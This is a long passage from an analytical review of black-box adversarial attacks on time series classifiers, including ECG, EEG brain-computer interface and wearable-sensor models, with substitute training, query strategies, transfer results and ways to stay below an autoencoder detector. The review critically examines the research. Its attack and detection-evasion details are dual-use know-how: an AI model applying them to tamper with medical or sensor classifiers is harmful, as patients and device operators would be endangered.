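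L = γ · H(σ(z_f / τ), σ(z_s / τ)) + (1 − γ) · H(y, σ(z_s))

Here z_f and z_s are the logits of the target and the substitute, σ converts logits into probabilities, and y is the true label. H is the cross-entropy, which is low when the second set of probabilities is close to the first. The first term measures how far the substitute's predictions are from the target's, the second measures how far they are from the true label, and γ sets the balance between the two terms.

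Dividing the logits by the temperature τ, set to 10, evens out the probabilities so that the substitute also learns from the less likely classes. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 without the division, but 0.55 and 0.45 with it.

With label-only access, the attacker has neither the target's logits nor the true labels. Karim and colleagues therefore set γ to 1, which removes the second term, and replaced the target's probabilities with 1 for the class it predicts and 0 for the rest. The loss becomes the negative logarithm of the probability that the substitute assigns to the predicted class. A substitute trained this way learns the target's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

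This attack needs few queries because the attacker submits each series only once. It takes about 30 queries on the archive's Car dataset, compared with 6,400 or more against MetaMind's classifier. However, the attacker never queries the target about altered series while training the substitute. Training only on natural recordings may leave the substitute's gradient poorly determined even if its labels match the target's, as with the two-input classifier whose data all lay on one line.

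### A second network that makes the changes

Instead of applying a gradient formula to the substitute, Karim and colleagues trained another network to produce the adversarial examples. This generator, which they call a gradient adversarial transformation network, receives a series x and the gradient of the substitute's probability for a chosen class t. It outputs an altered series x̂, and its training minimises:

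L = β · ‖x̂ − x‖² + ‖s(x̂) − r(s(x))‖²

The first term measures the distortion. In the second, s(x) is the substitute's set of probabilities for x, and r makes class t the most probable by replacing its probability with 1.5 times the highest one, then rescaling everything to add up to 1. If the substitute gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and t is the third class, the new probabilities are about 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The generator has to make t the most probable class, but it doesn't have to reduce the other probabilities to zero, which would usually take a larger change.

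With a larger weight β, the altered series stays closer to the original but fools the target less often. Karim and colleagues tried five values from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The method sets no fixed limit on the perturbation, so a single time step can change by any amount if the generator changes other steps less.

Once trained, the generator can alter a new series in a single pass, and Karim and colleagues suggest that a small portable device could run the attack. The fast gradient sign method needs no training beyond the substitute's, although they say that it, unlike their generator, requires retraining. It takes one gradient per series, which their generator also needs as part of its input. They did not try the fast gradient sign method on the same substitutes, so the study can't show whether the generator was worth training. The more recent *GENADA* (2026) also trains a generator, but teaches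 it to reproduce the output of a slower attack that takes many gradient steps.

### What data the attacker had

Each target was trained on its dataset's official training set. Karim and colleagues divided the official test set into two halves with the same mix of classes. The attacker used one half to query the target and train the substitute and the generator, and never saw the target's training data.

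This is a stricter separation than in many image experiments, where the substitute and target were trained on the same images. But the attacker still had real recordings from the same source, often many of them. According to Dau and colleagues, the StarLightCurves dataset has 1,000 training series and 8,236 test series, so the attacker had about four times as much data as the target, though without labels. *TimePoint* (2025), a paper on aligning time series, lists sizes that show a bigger imbalance for ECGFiveDays, where the target was trained on 23 heartbeats and the attacker had about 430. Someone attacking a hospital's classifier would more likely have less data than the hospital.

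An attack counted as successful if the target classified the original series correctly and the altered one incorrectly. The success counts for each dataset come from the half used to train the generator, according to the guide to the researchers' code, listed on ecosyste.ms as *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019). The trained generators also fooled the targets on the other half, where the attacks ranked in the same order by number of successes.

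### Results on 42 datasets

Karim and colleagues tested 42 of the archive's datasets, chosen because they came from sensors or medical monitors, where an attack could be a security concern. They reported the number of series that fooled each target but not the share. The table adds the share for seven datasets, calculated by dividing that number by half the size of the official test set. The distortion is the mean squared change per time step.

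| Dataset | Series attacked | Nearest neighbour fooled | Distortion | Convolutional network fooled | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | 9 (30%) | 0.058 | 3 (10%) | 0.113 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 1,920 | 576 (30%) | 0.160 | 402 (21%) | 0.269 |
| CinCECGTorso | 690 | 57 (8%) | 0.048 | 54 (8%) | 0.049 |
| ECG200 | 50 | 8 (16%) | 0.141 | 4 (8%) | 0.138 |
| ECG5000 | 2,250 | 108 (5%) | 0.183 | 25 (1%) | 0.153 |
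| ECGFiveDays | about 430 | 60 (14%) | 0.172 | 31 (7%) | 0.083 |
| StarLightCurves | 4,118 | 752 (18%) | 0.313 | 577 (14%) | 0.064 |

The attack succeeded 108 times on ECG5000 and 9 times on Car, but its success rate was far higher on Car. None of the rates is above 30%, whereas the attacks on MetaMind's digit classifier succeeded about 80% of the time.

The rates would be somewhat higher if they were calculated only over the series that the target originally classified correctly. They are also low partly because the generator always aimed for class 1. A series already in class 1 needed no change of label, so in a dataset with two equally common classes, about half the series were hardly attacked.

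The class the generator aimed for could decide whether the attack worked. On the Trace dataset, neither target misclassified any altered series when the generator aimed for class 1, but when it aimed for class 2, the nearest-neighbour classifier misclassified 9 and the convolutional network misclassified 1. The paper's claim that all 42 datasets were vulnerable depends on the class 2 results for Trace. To find the best class or the best value of β, an attacker would have to test altered series on the target, which takes more queries.

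For some datasets, the number of series attacked is uncertain. *TimePoint* lists 139 test series for Earthquakes. Half of that is about 70, but one of the attacks on the convolutional network fooled it 78 times. Dau and colleagues explain that an earlier release of the archive had accidentally swapped the training and test sets of 14 datasets, including Earthquakes, FordA and FordB. If Karim and colleagues used the swapped version, they attacked about 161 series. In that case, the label-only attack would have fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier about 21% of the time and the network about 3%.

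### Which target was easier to fool

Karim and colleagues also ran attacks with more access. For the convolutional network, the generator used the target's own gradient and needed no substitute. The nearest-neighbour classifier has no such gradient, so the attacker still trained a LeNet-5, but with the true labels and with probabilities computed from the target's distances. These probabilities came from the distance to the nearest stored series of each class, with closer classes getting higher values. The totals across all 42 datasets are:

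| Target | Label-only attack | Attack with more access |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with DTW | 6,589 | 6,449 |
| Fully convolutional network | 4,274 | 12,550 |

The paper gives conflicting accounts of these results. According to one passage, the label-only attack fools the convolutional network more often than either attack fools the nearest-neighbour classifier. According to another a few sentences later, the label-only attack fools the network least of all its targets. The detailed results support the later statement, since the label-only attack fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier more often on 32 datasets and the network more often on 7, with 3 ties. The paper concludes that the network is the more vulnerable of the two, but this is true only when the attacker can use the network's own gradient.

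Large datasets dominate the totals. Wafer alone accounts for 1,843 of the successes against the nearest-neighbour classifier. The comparison by dataset is therefore a better guide, although many of the datasets are small. Dau and colleagues warn that small differences can look important when a dataset has only one fixed test set. In one case, rounding the data to six decimal places instead of eight changed some accuracy figures by as much as 6%.

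For the convolutional network, using the substitute instead of the target's own gradient led to about two-thirds fewer successes. The substitute did better on five datasets, however, which suggests that the generator did not always make full use of the target's gradient. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, probabilities and true labels gave the attacker no statistically significant advantage over the target's labels alone (p = 0.19), so hiding the distances would have given an operator little protection from this attack.

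The target's training data could change which classifier is easier to fool. According to Dau and colleagues, two datasets of electricity use by the same freezers share a test set, but one has a smaller training set. The label-only attack fooled the convolutional network 182 times with the larger training set and 787 times with the smaller one. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, the count fell from 612 to 139. That fall may be partly because the nearest-neighbour classifier was less accurate with the smaller training set, as the count excludes series it got wrong before the attack. Chance may also have contributed, because the test set was divided at random.

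### How large the changes were

Karim and colleagues describe the perturbations that fooled the convolutional network in the label-only attack as indiscernible, but someone comparing the original and perturbed curves would probably notice them. The mean squared change averages 0.117 for that attack and 0.137 for the label-only attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier. The archive's older datasets, which include all seven in the table, are scaled so that each series has a standard deviation of 1. A mean squared change of 0.117 therefore corresponds to a typical change of about 0.34 standard deviations at each time step.

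The average also doesn't show how the change is spread over the series. In a heartbeat of 96 measurements, a single spike of 3 standard deviations gives a mean squared change of 0.094, and so does a change of about 0.31 standard deviations at every step. A viewer would spot the spike but might take the even change for noise, especially if the original recording was rough. The figures also seem to cover every series the generator produced, successful or not, because Trace has a distortion figure even though no attack on it succeeded.

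Success counts are hard to compare when the distortion differs. On one dataset of fetal heart recordings, the label-only attack fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier 69 times with a distortion of 0.002, while the attack with more access fooled it 759 times with a distortion of 0.097. On a closely related dataset, where both attacks had a distortion of about 0.1, they succeeded 758 and 760 times. The gap on the first dataset is therefore not strong evidence for hiding probabilities and distances.

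### A single substitute design

The paper defines a black-box attack differently in its introduction and its method section. In the introduction, the attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure. In the method section, the attacker sees only labels and has no access to the model's internals or training data. The experiments follow the stricter definition, because the attacker used the same LeNet-5 regardless of the target's architecture.

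The study tested only one substitute architecture on time series, a small image network, so it can't show whether the choice of architecture matters. The substitute worked to some extent against two very different classifiers. However, the convolutional network resisted attacks through the substitute much better than attacks with its own gradient, so a better substitute could have improved the results. It is unknown how much of that gap came from the architecture, since the limited number of queries or training on labels alone could also have contributed.

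LeNet-5's fully connected layers may have been a disadvantage because they have separate weights for different positions in the series, so the network can learn that a peak matters only at a particular time. Both targets are more tolerant of delays. DTW can match a late peak with an early one, and the convolutional network averages its filters' outputs over time, which discards most of the information about when a pattern occurred. A substitute with the same kind of averaging might have had gradients closer to the targets'. Testing this would only require training several substitute designs on the same recorded labels and attacking both targets through each.

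The results also do not show that a convolutional substitute works best against a convolutional target. LeNet-5 fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier more often than it fooled the convolutional network, but the nearest-neighbour classifier may have been easier to fool. The attacker cannot compute a gradient for that classifier's labels, so it has no direct attack to use as a benchmark, as it does for the network.

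### Several measurements at each time step

Karim and Darabi worked with Harford to extend the attack to multivariate series, which record several measurements at once, such as acceleration along three axes. A first version in 2020 fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW and a fully convolutional network on all 18 datasets tested. The journal version, *Generating Adversarial Samples on Multivariate Time Series using Variational Autoencoders* (Harford, Karim and Darabi, 2021), used 30 datasets and the same two kinds of target.

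The attacker still distils the target into a substitute, but the journal version replaces the generator with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a range of possible short codes, picks one at random, and reconstructs a full series from it. Harford and colleagues report that this raised the share of successful attacks and that the trained generator also worked on new series without retraining. The improvement came from the generator, so it is little evidence about which substitute to use.

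Harford and colleagues also tested a simple defence, which made the classifiers less vulnerable while keeping their accuracy. The 2019 study had only recommended that developers add adversarial examples to their training data and report robustness alongside accuracy.

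## Brain-signal classifiers attacked through other networks

Karim and colleagues tried only one substitute design on time series. Zhang and Wu (2019) compared three on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, they used each network as both a target and a substitute, and tested every pairing on three datasets.

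### Three tasks and three networks

A brain–computer interface uses an EEG classifier to turn brain signals into commands, for example to steer a wheelchair. The classifier receives a short segment of signal, with one time series per electrode. In the P300 dataset, eight people watched six images flash on a laptop, and the classifier had to recognise the brain's response to the target image. The ERN dataset contains 16 people's responses to feedback about an error. For the third dataset, nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the first two tasks, which have two classes, and 25% on the third, which has four.

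About five in six P300 segments belong to the same class, so a classifier that always predicted that class would be right 83% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so the same classifier would score only 50%. The EEG accuracies below are balanced unless stated otherwise.

All three networks are convolutional. EEGNet has only about 1,000 parameters. DeepCNN has four convolutional blocks and many more parameters. ShallowCNN is a shallower version of DeepCNN, with larger filters in its first block and a different activation function.

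Zhang and Wu used the fast gradient sign method with the substitute's own prediction in place of the true class, which an attacker may not know. The perturbations were about a tenth of the size of the signal for P300 and ERN (ε = 0.1) and a twentieth for imagined movement (ε = 0.05). Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The perturbations in the attacks by Karim and colleagues were larger, at about a third of the size of the signal. Small changes may add up to more in EEG, because a P300 segment has 8,192 values (32 electrodes at 256 time steps), compared with 96 for an ECG200 heartbeat.

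### With the target's training data

In one set of tests, the attacker had the labelled segments used to train the target but did not know the target's design or weights. The attacker trained a substitute on the same segments without querying the target. The table shows the target's accuracy before and after the attack, averaged over classifiers trained separately for each person.

| Task | Target | Before attack | EEGNet substitute | DeepCNN substitute | ShallowCNN substitute |
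|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 79.2% | 24.9% | 30.2% | 65.4% |
| P300 | DeepCNN | 80.5% | 37.2% | 31.2% | 67.3% |
| P300 | ShallowCNN | 76.7% | 61.8% | 58.9% | 33.4% |
| ERN | EEGNet | 75.1% | 40.7% | 52.7% | 67.0% |
| ERN | DeepCNN | 71.0% | 56.9% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| ERN | ShallowCNN | 65.9% | 62.8% | 60.6% | 48.6% |
| Movement | EEGNet | 67.0% | 23.1% | 47.6% | 35.9% |
| Movement | DeepCNN | 53.2% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 35.9% |
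| Movement | ShallowCNN | 75.1% | 61.8% | 56.4% | 23.0% |

The substitute with the same design as the target did best in eight of the nine cases. On average, matching substitutes reduced accuracy to 34.7% and the others to 54.1%. In a second version of the experiment, the targets classified signals from people who were not in the training data. Matching substitutes again did best in eight of nine cases, but their average advantage shrank from 19 percentage points to 7.5.

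On the P300 task, EEGNet and DeepCNN were good substitutes for each other, but neither worked well as a substitute for ShallowCNN, and ShallowCNN didn't work well as a substitute for either of them. Differences in the perturbations may explain these results. EEGNet's perturbations consisted mostly of slow waves of 3 to 5 cycles per second, and DeepCNN's were only a little more varied, while ShallowCNN's covered all frequencies and times almost evenly.

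### With only the target's answers

For the black-box tests, Zhang and Wu trained each target classifier on recordings from 7 people in the P300 dataset, 14 in ERN or 7 in the imagined movement dataset. The attacker had recordings from one or two other people, as if they had bought the device and worn it. The attacker labelled these recordings by querying the target, then ran two rounds of Jacobian-based augmentation, with the step reversed to raise the substitute's loss.

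If the attacker used every imagined-movement segment from two people, the two doublings would bring the total to 4,608 queries, more than the roughly 3,200 labelled segments used to build the target.

| Task | Target | Before attack | EEGNet substitute | DeepCNN substitute | ShallowCNN substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 71.8% | 41.9% | 55.1% | 55.6% |
| P300 | DeepCNN | 74.0% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 48.1% |
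| P300 | ShallowCNN | 71.6% | 61.9% | 55.1% | 43.0% |
| ERN | EEGNet | 76.1% | 32.9% | 50.2% | 70.1% |
| ERN | DeepCNN | 74.6% | 36.4% | 39.6% | 71.1% |
| ERN | ShallowCNN | 74.0% | 38.6% | 39.1% | 57.2% |
| Movement | EEGNet | 55.7% | 23.4% | 25.7% | 29.9% |
| Movement | DeepCNN | 51.9% | 44.5% | 44.8% | 43.5% |
| Movement | ShallowCNN | 62.0% | 54.1% | 50.5% | 44.7% |

Zhang and Wu conclude that the attack generally worked best when the substitute and target had the same design. This holds in seven of nine table rows by raw accuracy, but in only five by balanced accuracy. Against ShallowCNN on the ERN task, the matching substitute was the worst of the three by 18 points.

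Knowing the target's design would have barely helped the attacker here. Accuracy fell to 41.2% on average when the substitute always matched the target's design, and to 41.6% when the substitute was always EEGNet. Always using ShallowCNN was much less effective, reducing accuracy only to 51.5%. These figures come from a single division of the people into target and attacker groups, and another division could change the order.

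### Querying along the substitute's boundary

In *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jiang, Zhang and Wu (2019) kept the three datasets and networks but changed how the attacker generates queries. Jacobian-based augmentation moves every existing segment by a fixed step, however far it is from a decision boundary. Their method instead searches for inputs near the substitute's decision boundary.

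The attacker picks two segments with different labels, x⁺ and x⁻, and has the substitute label their average. The average then replaces whichever of the two has the same label. Ten such steps shrink the gap between the pair about a thousandfold and require no queries to the target, because only the substitute labels the averages.

Queries made this way could still bunch together in one region, so the program adds a sideways move:

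query = (x⁺ + x⁻)/2 + q · u

Here u is a random direction perpendicular to the line between the pair, and q sets the size of the move. The attacker sends only this final segment to the target, adds the target's output to the training set, and retrains the substitute after each batch.

Suppose a substitute with two inputs changes its label where x₁ = 0, and the pair is (4, 0) and (−2, 0). The search converges on (0, 0), and a sideways move of length 1 gives (0, 1) or (0, −1), which are also on the boundary. In a real network the boundary is curved and rarely at right angles to the line between the pair, so the query may land some distance from it. The search uses the substitute's boundary, so the queries are close to the target's boundary, as Jiang and colleagues describe them, only once the two boundaries are similar.

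The attacker can also choose how many queries to add in each round, instead of doubling the set.

### What the new queries save

Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods with equal numbers of queries over many divisions of the people: all 8 for P300, 120 for ERN and 36 for imagined movement. Before the attack, the targets' average accuracy was 68.4%. Averaging the results over the three tasks gives these accuracies after the attack:

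| Substitute | Jacobian-based queries | Boundary queries |
|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | 52.1% | 47.1% |
| Different design | 59.1% | 56.8% |

Boundary queries gave the stronger attack in 24 of 27 pairings, and the difference was under 1 point in the other three. The average gain was about 3 points, and it was twice as large when the substitute and target had the same design. Matching the target's design helped more than improving the queries, giving an advantage of 7 to 10 points over other designs.

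The saving in queries can be larger than these modest gains suggest. With EEGNet as both target and substitute on P300, 3,000 boundary queries worked about as well as 6,200 Jacobian-based ones. Both totals exclude the 200 segments that the attacker labelled at the start. The paper also highlights a 13-point improvement in raw accuracy for one P300 pairing after 400 new queries, but the improvement in balanced accuracy was 5 points.

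The repeated divisions also give better evidence on whether a matching substitute works best. It did best in eight of nine cases with Jacobian-based queries and in seven of nine with boundary queries. It was the best substitute against ShallowCNN on the ERN task, although it had been the worst there in the earlier study. The earlier result may have come from an unusual division of the people, but the two studies also used different numbers of query rounds.

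An attacker who did not know the target's design could still do fairly well by always using the same substitute network. DeepCNN was the best substitute, reducing accuracy to 54.0% with Jacobian-based queries and 51.2% with boundary queries. Knowing the target's design would have lowered accuracy by a further 2 and 4 points respectively.

### How far the results depend on EEG

The datasets contain only 8, 16 and 9 people, and brain signals differ considerably between people. The 120 ERN divisions all reuse the same 16 people, so they are not independent tests. In one respect, the small groups make the black-box result more impressive, because recordings from one or two people outside the target model's training data were enough to train a useful substitute.

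Low accuracy before the attack makes the accuracy after it harder to interpret, because the attack pushes each segment away from its predicted class and can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If it reversed every answer on a two-class task, a target with 79% accuracy would end up with 21%, not 0%. An attack using the target's own gradient lowered EEGNet's accuracy on P300 from 79.2% to 22.0%, so it reversed nearly every answer. On imagined movement, the DeepCNN target was right only about half the time before the attack. Its accuracies after attacks through the three substitutes were within about a point of one another, too close to rank the substitutes.

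All three networks use convolution, which may also make the choice of design seem less important than it is. Zhang and Wu tested one classifier outside this group, which had won an EEG competition in 2015 without using a neural network. It classified averages of ten P300 segments with 89.3% accuracy. Random noise reduced this to 77.8%, and perturbations made on the three networks reduced it to between 55.0% and 69.6%. The lowest of these figures is close to guessing, although the attacks were less effective than those on the networks, as the researchers note.

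*EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, a 2020 survey, points out that the attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each segment and needs the complete segment before doing so. By then, the device may already have received the signal.

### Public EEG encoders

Some recent EEG classifiers share most of their design because their developers start from the same public encoder, a network already trained on a large collection of recordings. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked such classifiers without querying them. The attacker had the encoder and 20 labelled segments per class, but not the finished classifier.

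The method averages the encoder's outputs for each class into a prototype. It scores a new segment by its similarity to each prototype and follows the gradient that makes the correct class less likely. Before comparing outputs, it rescales them so that large differences between segments of the same class count for less.

The attack reduced accuracy across three tasks and three general-purpose encoders by an average of 31.8 points when the developer had trained only a new final layer, and by 14.0 points when the developer had retrained the whole network. On the imagined-movement task, it reduced the accuracy of targets with only a new final layer by 24 to 32 points, compared with 4 to 16 points when the attacker trained a substitute classifier on the same few examples.

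The prototypes reduce the need to train a substitute, but the attacker still has to know which encoder the developer used. Cong and colleagues always gave the attacker the right encoder, so their results do not show how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack.

### Heart traces, movement sensors and medical images

Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, made a single perturbation for all electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), so an attacker doesn't need to know each recording in advance. They made it on a convolutional network, which it fooled 82.5% of the time. It also fooled a ResNet 58.1% of the time and a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer 31.0% of the time. An older method, under the same limits on size and smoothness, fooled the same three networks 80.3%, 16.6% and 34.8% of the time, respectively. The ResNet was easier to fool than the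 hybrid with Jia and Liao's method but harder with the older one, so the attack method affected which architecture seemed more vulnerable.

In wearable sensors, differences in data could matter more than differences in classifier design. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) trained a neural network and five other kinds of classifier on the same data to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. On two datasets, untargeted adversarial examples made on the network with the basic iterative method fooled the other classifiers 80% to 90% of the time. On a third, recorded during people's daily routines, they succeeded 52% to 80% of the time. The perturbation budget was large, allowing changes of up to a quarter of each input's full range.

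Sah and Ghasemzadeh then gave the source and target the same convolutional design but trained them on different datasets. For one pair of datasets, the same attack at a much smaller budget fooled the source 86.9% of the time and the target 0.19% of the time. With the large budget, it fooled the target 8.0% of the time. For another pair, it fooled the target 82% of the time with some settings, so how well the attack transferred depended heavily on the datasets. Training these sources on the target's answers might have reduced the mismatch, but they did not do this.

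Two studies of medical images suggest that the type of network matters when the attacker has suitable data. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), attacks between vision transformers succeeded 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, and attacks between convolutional networks 72% to 82.4%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* tested an attack on a Swin transformer that classified malaria microscopy images. The attacker had the clinical dataset but used a convolutional network, MobileNetV3, as the substitute. The attack reduced the substitute's accuracy to zero with ε = 0.03, but the transformer still had 82% accuracy with ε = 0.1.

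## Attacks across time series architectures, and attacks without a substitute

Time series classifiers include transformers and recurrent networks as well as convolutional networks like the three in the EEG studies. A recurrent network, such as the widely used long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads a series one time step at a time and updates a running summary, called the hidden state, with each new measurement. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture needs either attacks that work across architectures or a method that doesn't require a substitute.

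Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, recommend attacking without a substitute model. They argue that time series classifiers are too varied to imitate, that existing direct searches work poorly on some of them, and that simple detectors catch most of the altered series.

### The argument against substitutes

Ding and colleagues argue that convolutional, recurrent and attention-based networks classify time series so differently that a substitute will rarely imitate an unknown target well. As evidence, they report that attacks through a substitute succeeded only 2.3% of the time against a recurrent network that reads the series in both directions. This was the lowest of five results, and the same method succeeded 33.0% of the time against a plain convolutional network. Ding and colleagues do not name the substitute's architecture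 or compare it with others, so their tests show that one substitute did badly, but not that the variety of targets was the reason.

An attacker who can see the target's scores could instead search directly, estimating the gradient from small random changes to the whole series. Ding and colleagues argue that this works on convolutional networks, which behave almost linearly, but not on recurrent or attention-based ones. These multiply variables together and use curved functions, which makes the loss strongly non-convex, with many separate peaks and valleys. Ding and colleagues support this argument with an upper bound on the search's error. The bound grows with the number of input values and the steepness of the loss, but a higher bound doesn't show that the actual error is larger.

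Their worked example is the function x₁ · x₂. At the point (3, 1), its gradient is (1, 3), but an estimate from a single change in the direction (1, −1) is (−2, 2), which has the wrong sign for x₁. The estimate is wrong because it uses too few directions, not because the function is non-convex. The linear function x₁ + 3x₂ is convex and has the same gradient, and it gives the same wrong estimate. A change in the direction (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and the average of the two estimates is the true gradient, (1, 3).

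To detect attacks, a defender can train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on normal series and flag any new series it reconstructs badly. The measurements in a series depend closely on one another, so changing all of them slightly tends to produce a series unlike any normal one.

Ding and colleagues found that, on the UWave dataset, an attacker had to keep the total change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) below 0.08 to avoid detection. Each UWave series has 315 time steps of three measurements, or 945 values. A total of 0.08 allows a change of about 0.0026 per value if it is spread evenly over all of them, or about 0.018, seven times as much, if it is spread over a fiftieth of them. The paper gives 0.0001 and 0.005, apparently from dividing by the number of values instead of its square root. An attacker should therefore make larger changes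 to a few time steps.

This is a good reason to change fewer time steps, but not to give up substitutes. The autoencoder also detected nearly all the series altered by direct searches that changed every time step. An attacker could use a substitute's gradient to pick a few important time steps, though Ding and colleagues did not test this.

### Searching for the time steps that matter

Their own method, BlackTreeS, uses the target's scores to find the time steps worth changing. It divides the series into four regions and measures the importance of each:

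importance = |r(x + h · e) − r(x)| / h

Here r is the loss for the class the attacker wants, calculated from the target's scores. The vector e is 1 at every time step in the region and 0 elsewhere, and h is a small number. The program divides the most important regions into four again, keeping up to 20 at each level, until each region is a single time step. It then changes one value at a time to estimate the gradient at the selected steps, adjusts those values, and repeats the search if the attack has not worked. It changes at most 100 positions.

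On UWave, each round of the search would take roughly 200 queries, plus about 60 for the gradient estimates, compared with 945 to test every value separately. Searching by region is less accurate, however, because a region appears unimportant if raising one measurement increases the loss and raising its neighbour reduces it equally. In tests on three targets, the region measure identified the 50 most important positions with 81% to 88% accuracy, compared with 92% to 96% for testing values separately.

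The search was still worthwhile. When Ding and colleagues chose the positions at random instead, the average success rate on UWave fell from 57.5% to 27.5%, and the detection rate rose from 14.3% to 49.8%.

### Results with and without a substitute

Ding and colleagues ran targeted attacks with ε = 0.3 against five classifiers on UWave, which has eight classes. NES and AutoZOOM are earlier direct searches that change the whole series at once. The last column shows how often the autoencoder detected the altered series, averaged over the five targets.

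| Attack | Two-way recurrent | LSTM | Plain convolutional | Temporal convolutional | Attention-based | Average | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent with the target's gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% | 58.0% | 47.7% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| Through a substitute | 2.3% | 6.8% | 33.0% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 99.8% |
| NES | 1.1% | 5.7% | 17.1% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 100.0% |
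| AutoZOOM | 18.2% | 19.3% | 100.0% | 56.8% | 67.1% | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| BlackTreeS | 26.1% | 27.3% | 100.0% | 60.2% | 73.9% | 57.5% | 14.3% |

BlackTreeS did far better than the substitute on every target, but the comparison puts substitutes at a disadvantage. Ding and colleagues reported only targeted attacks, and Liu and colleagues had found that targeted attacks on images rarely transfer from a single substitute. Direct search was not always better, since NES did worse than the substitute on every target.

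AutoZOOM and BlackTreeS had no access to the target's gradient, but on average both beat the attack that used it. That attack should have been the strongest, so its settings were probably far from ideal. If the attack through the substitute used similar settings, some of its failures may have come from how the attacker followed the gradient and not from the substitute.

SPSA, another search that changes the whole series, identified the most important positions with 75% to 76% accuracy on the two-way recurrent, plain convolutional and attention-based networks, but fooled them 14.8%, 98.9% and 51.1% of the time, respectively. The accuracy of the estimates can't account for most of that range, so the results also don't fit the explanation that recurrent networks resist direct search because their gradients are harder to estimate.

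BlackTreeS had only a slightly higher success rate than AutoZOOM. On the bidirectional recurrent network, the rates were 26.1% and 18.2%, a difference of seven out of 88 test series. BlackTreeS's clearest advantage is in avoiding detection.

### From one convolutional network to another, and to an LSTM

Untargeted attacks can transfer well between time series networks of the same type. Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, used a ResNet to alter test series, then gave them to a fully convolutional network trained on the same data. The second network's accuracy fell by 38.2% with the fast gradient sign method and by 42.8% with the basic iterative method. Access to the target's training data gave the attacker a large advantage, and both networks were convolutional.

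In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) took the series that Fawaz and colleagues had altered with the iterative method and tested them on LSTM classifiers for ten datasets. They report an average success rate of 19.54%, which includes the LSTMs' ordinary mistakes. On ECG200, for example, the LSTM misclassified 26% of the original heartbeats and 27% of the altered ones.

On four of the ten datasets, the number of altered series differs from the number in the test set, so the error rates before and after the attack may cover different series. On the other six, the attack raised the LSTMs' average error rate only from 15.4% to 16.0%, although it had greatly reduced a convolutional network's accuracy. The two studies averaged over different datasets, but this is the most direct evidence here that attacks may not transfer from convolutional to recurrent classifiers.

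### Four forecasting models attacked through one another

A more complete comparison exists for forecasting rather than classification. A forecasting model predicts future values, so an attack has no label to change and can only affect how wrong the predictions are. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) used each of four models as a substitute to attack the others. The models were the fully connected FreTS, the recurrent SegRNN, the convolutional TimesNet and the transformer iTransformer. The attacker could change each measurement by up to 10% of its value.

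The table shows how much the attack increased each target's mean squared error, averaged over three datasets: electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic. Where the substitute and target are the same, the attacker used the target's own gradient rather than the gradient of a second network with the same design.

| Target | FreTS as substitute | SegRNN | TimesNet | iTransformer |
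|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 11.5% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| SegRNN | 7.3% | 9.8% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| TimesNet | 4.5% | 5.6% | 17.8% | 1.3% |
| iTransformer | 11.1% | 11.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% |

FreTS and SegRNN were the best substitutes for every other model. TimesNet and iTransformer were the most vulnerable to attacks computed from their own gradients but made poor substitutes, so an attack that badly damages the substitute may not transfer well. SegRNN, the recurrent model, was the best substitute on average, so recurrence alone doesn't prevent attacks from transferring.

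Some attacks failed, which the averages don't show. On the traffic data, all three attacks through other models reduced SegRNN's error by 0.1% to 2.7%, while an attack using SegRNN's own gradient increased it by 4.0%.

Su and colleagues also dealt with a problem that doesn't arise with images. A forecasting model reads overlapping stretches of a series, so the same measurement can appear in up to 96 inputs. Most attacks alter each input separately and may change that measurement differently each time, which is impossible in a real record. Su and colleagues add up the gradients from all the inputs that contain a measurement and change it only once. On the electricity consumption data, attacks made this way and sent to other models increased the error by 8.0% on average, compared with 4.4% for the best earlier method under the same restriction. An attacker tampering with a sensor would also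 be limited to one change per measurement if a classifier received the readings in overlapping stretches.

### Transfer within one type of network

In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks transfer between transformers of different sizes. The transformers identified which of 11 methods a radio transmitter was using to encode data. The target had about 231,000 parameters, and the two substitutes had about 103,000 and 802,000.

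Projected gradient descent with perturbations about a tenth of the signal's amplitude made the undefended target misclassify around 36% of signals when it used either substitute's gradient, and about 63% when it used the target's own. When the researchers reduced the perturbation's power tenfold, the target still misclassified about 21% of the signals altered through the smaller substitute, but many of these were probably mistakes it would have made without the attack. The substitute's size made little difference. All the networks were transformers, so the test didn't measure transfer to or from other architectures.

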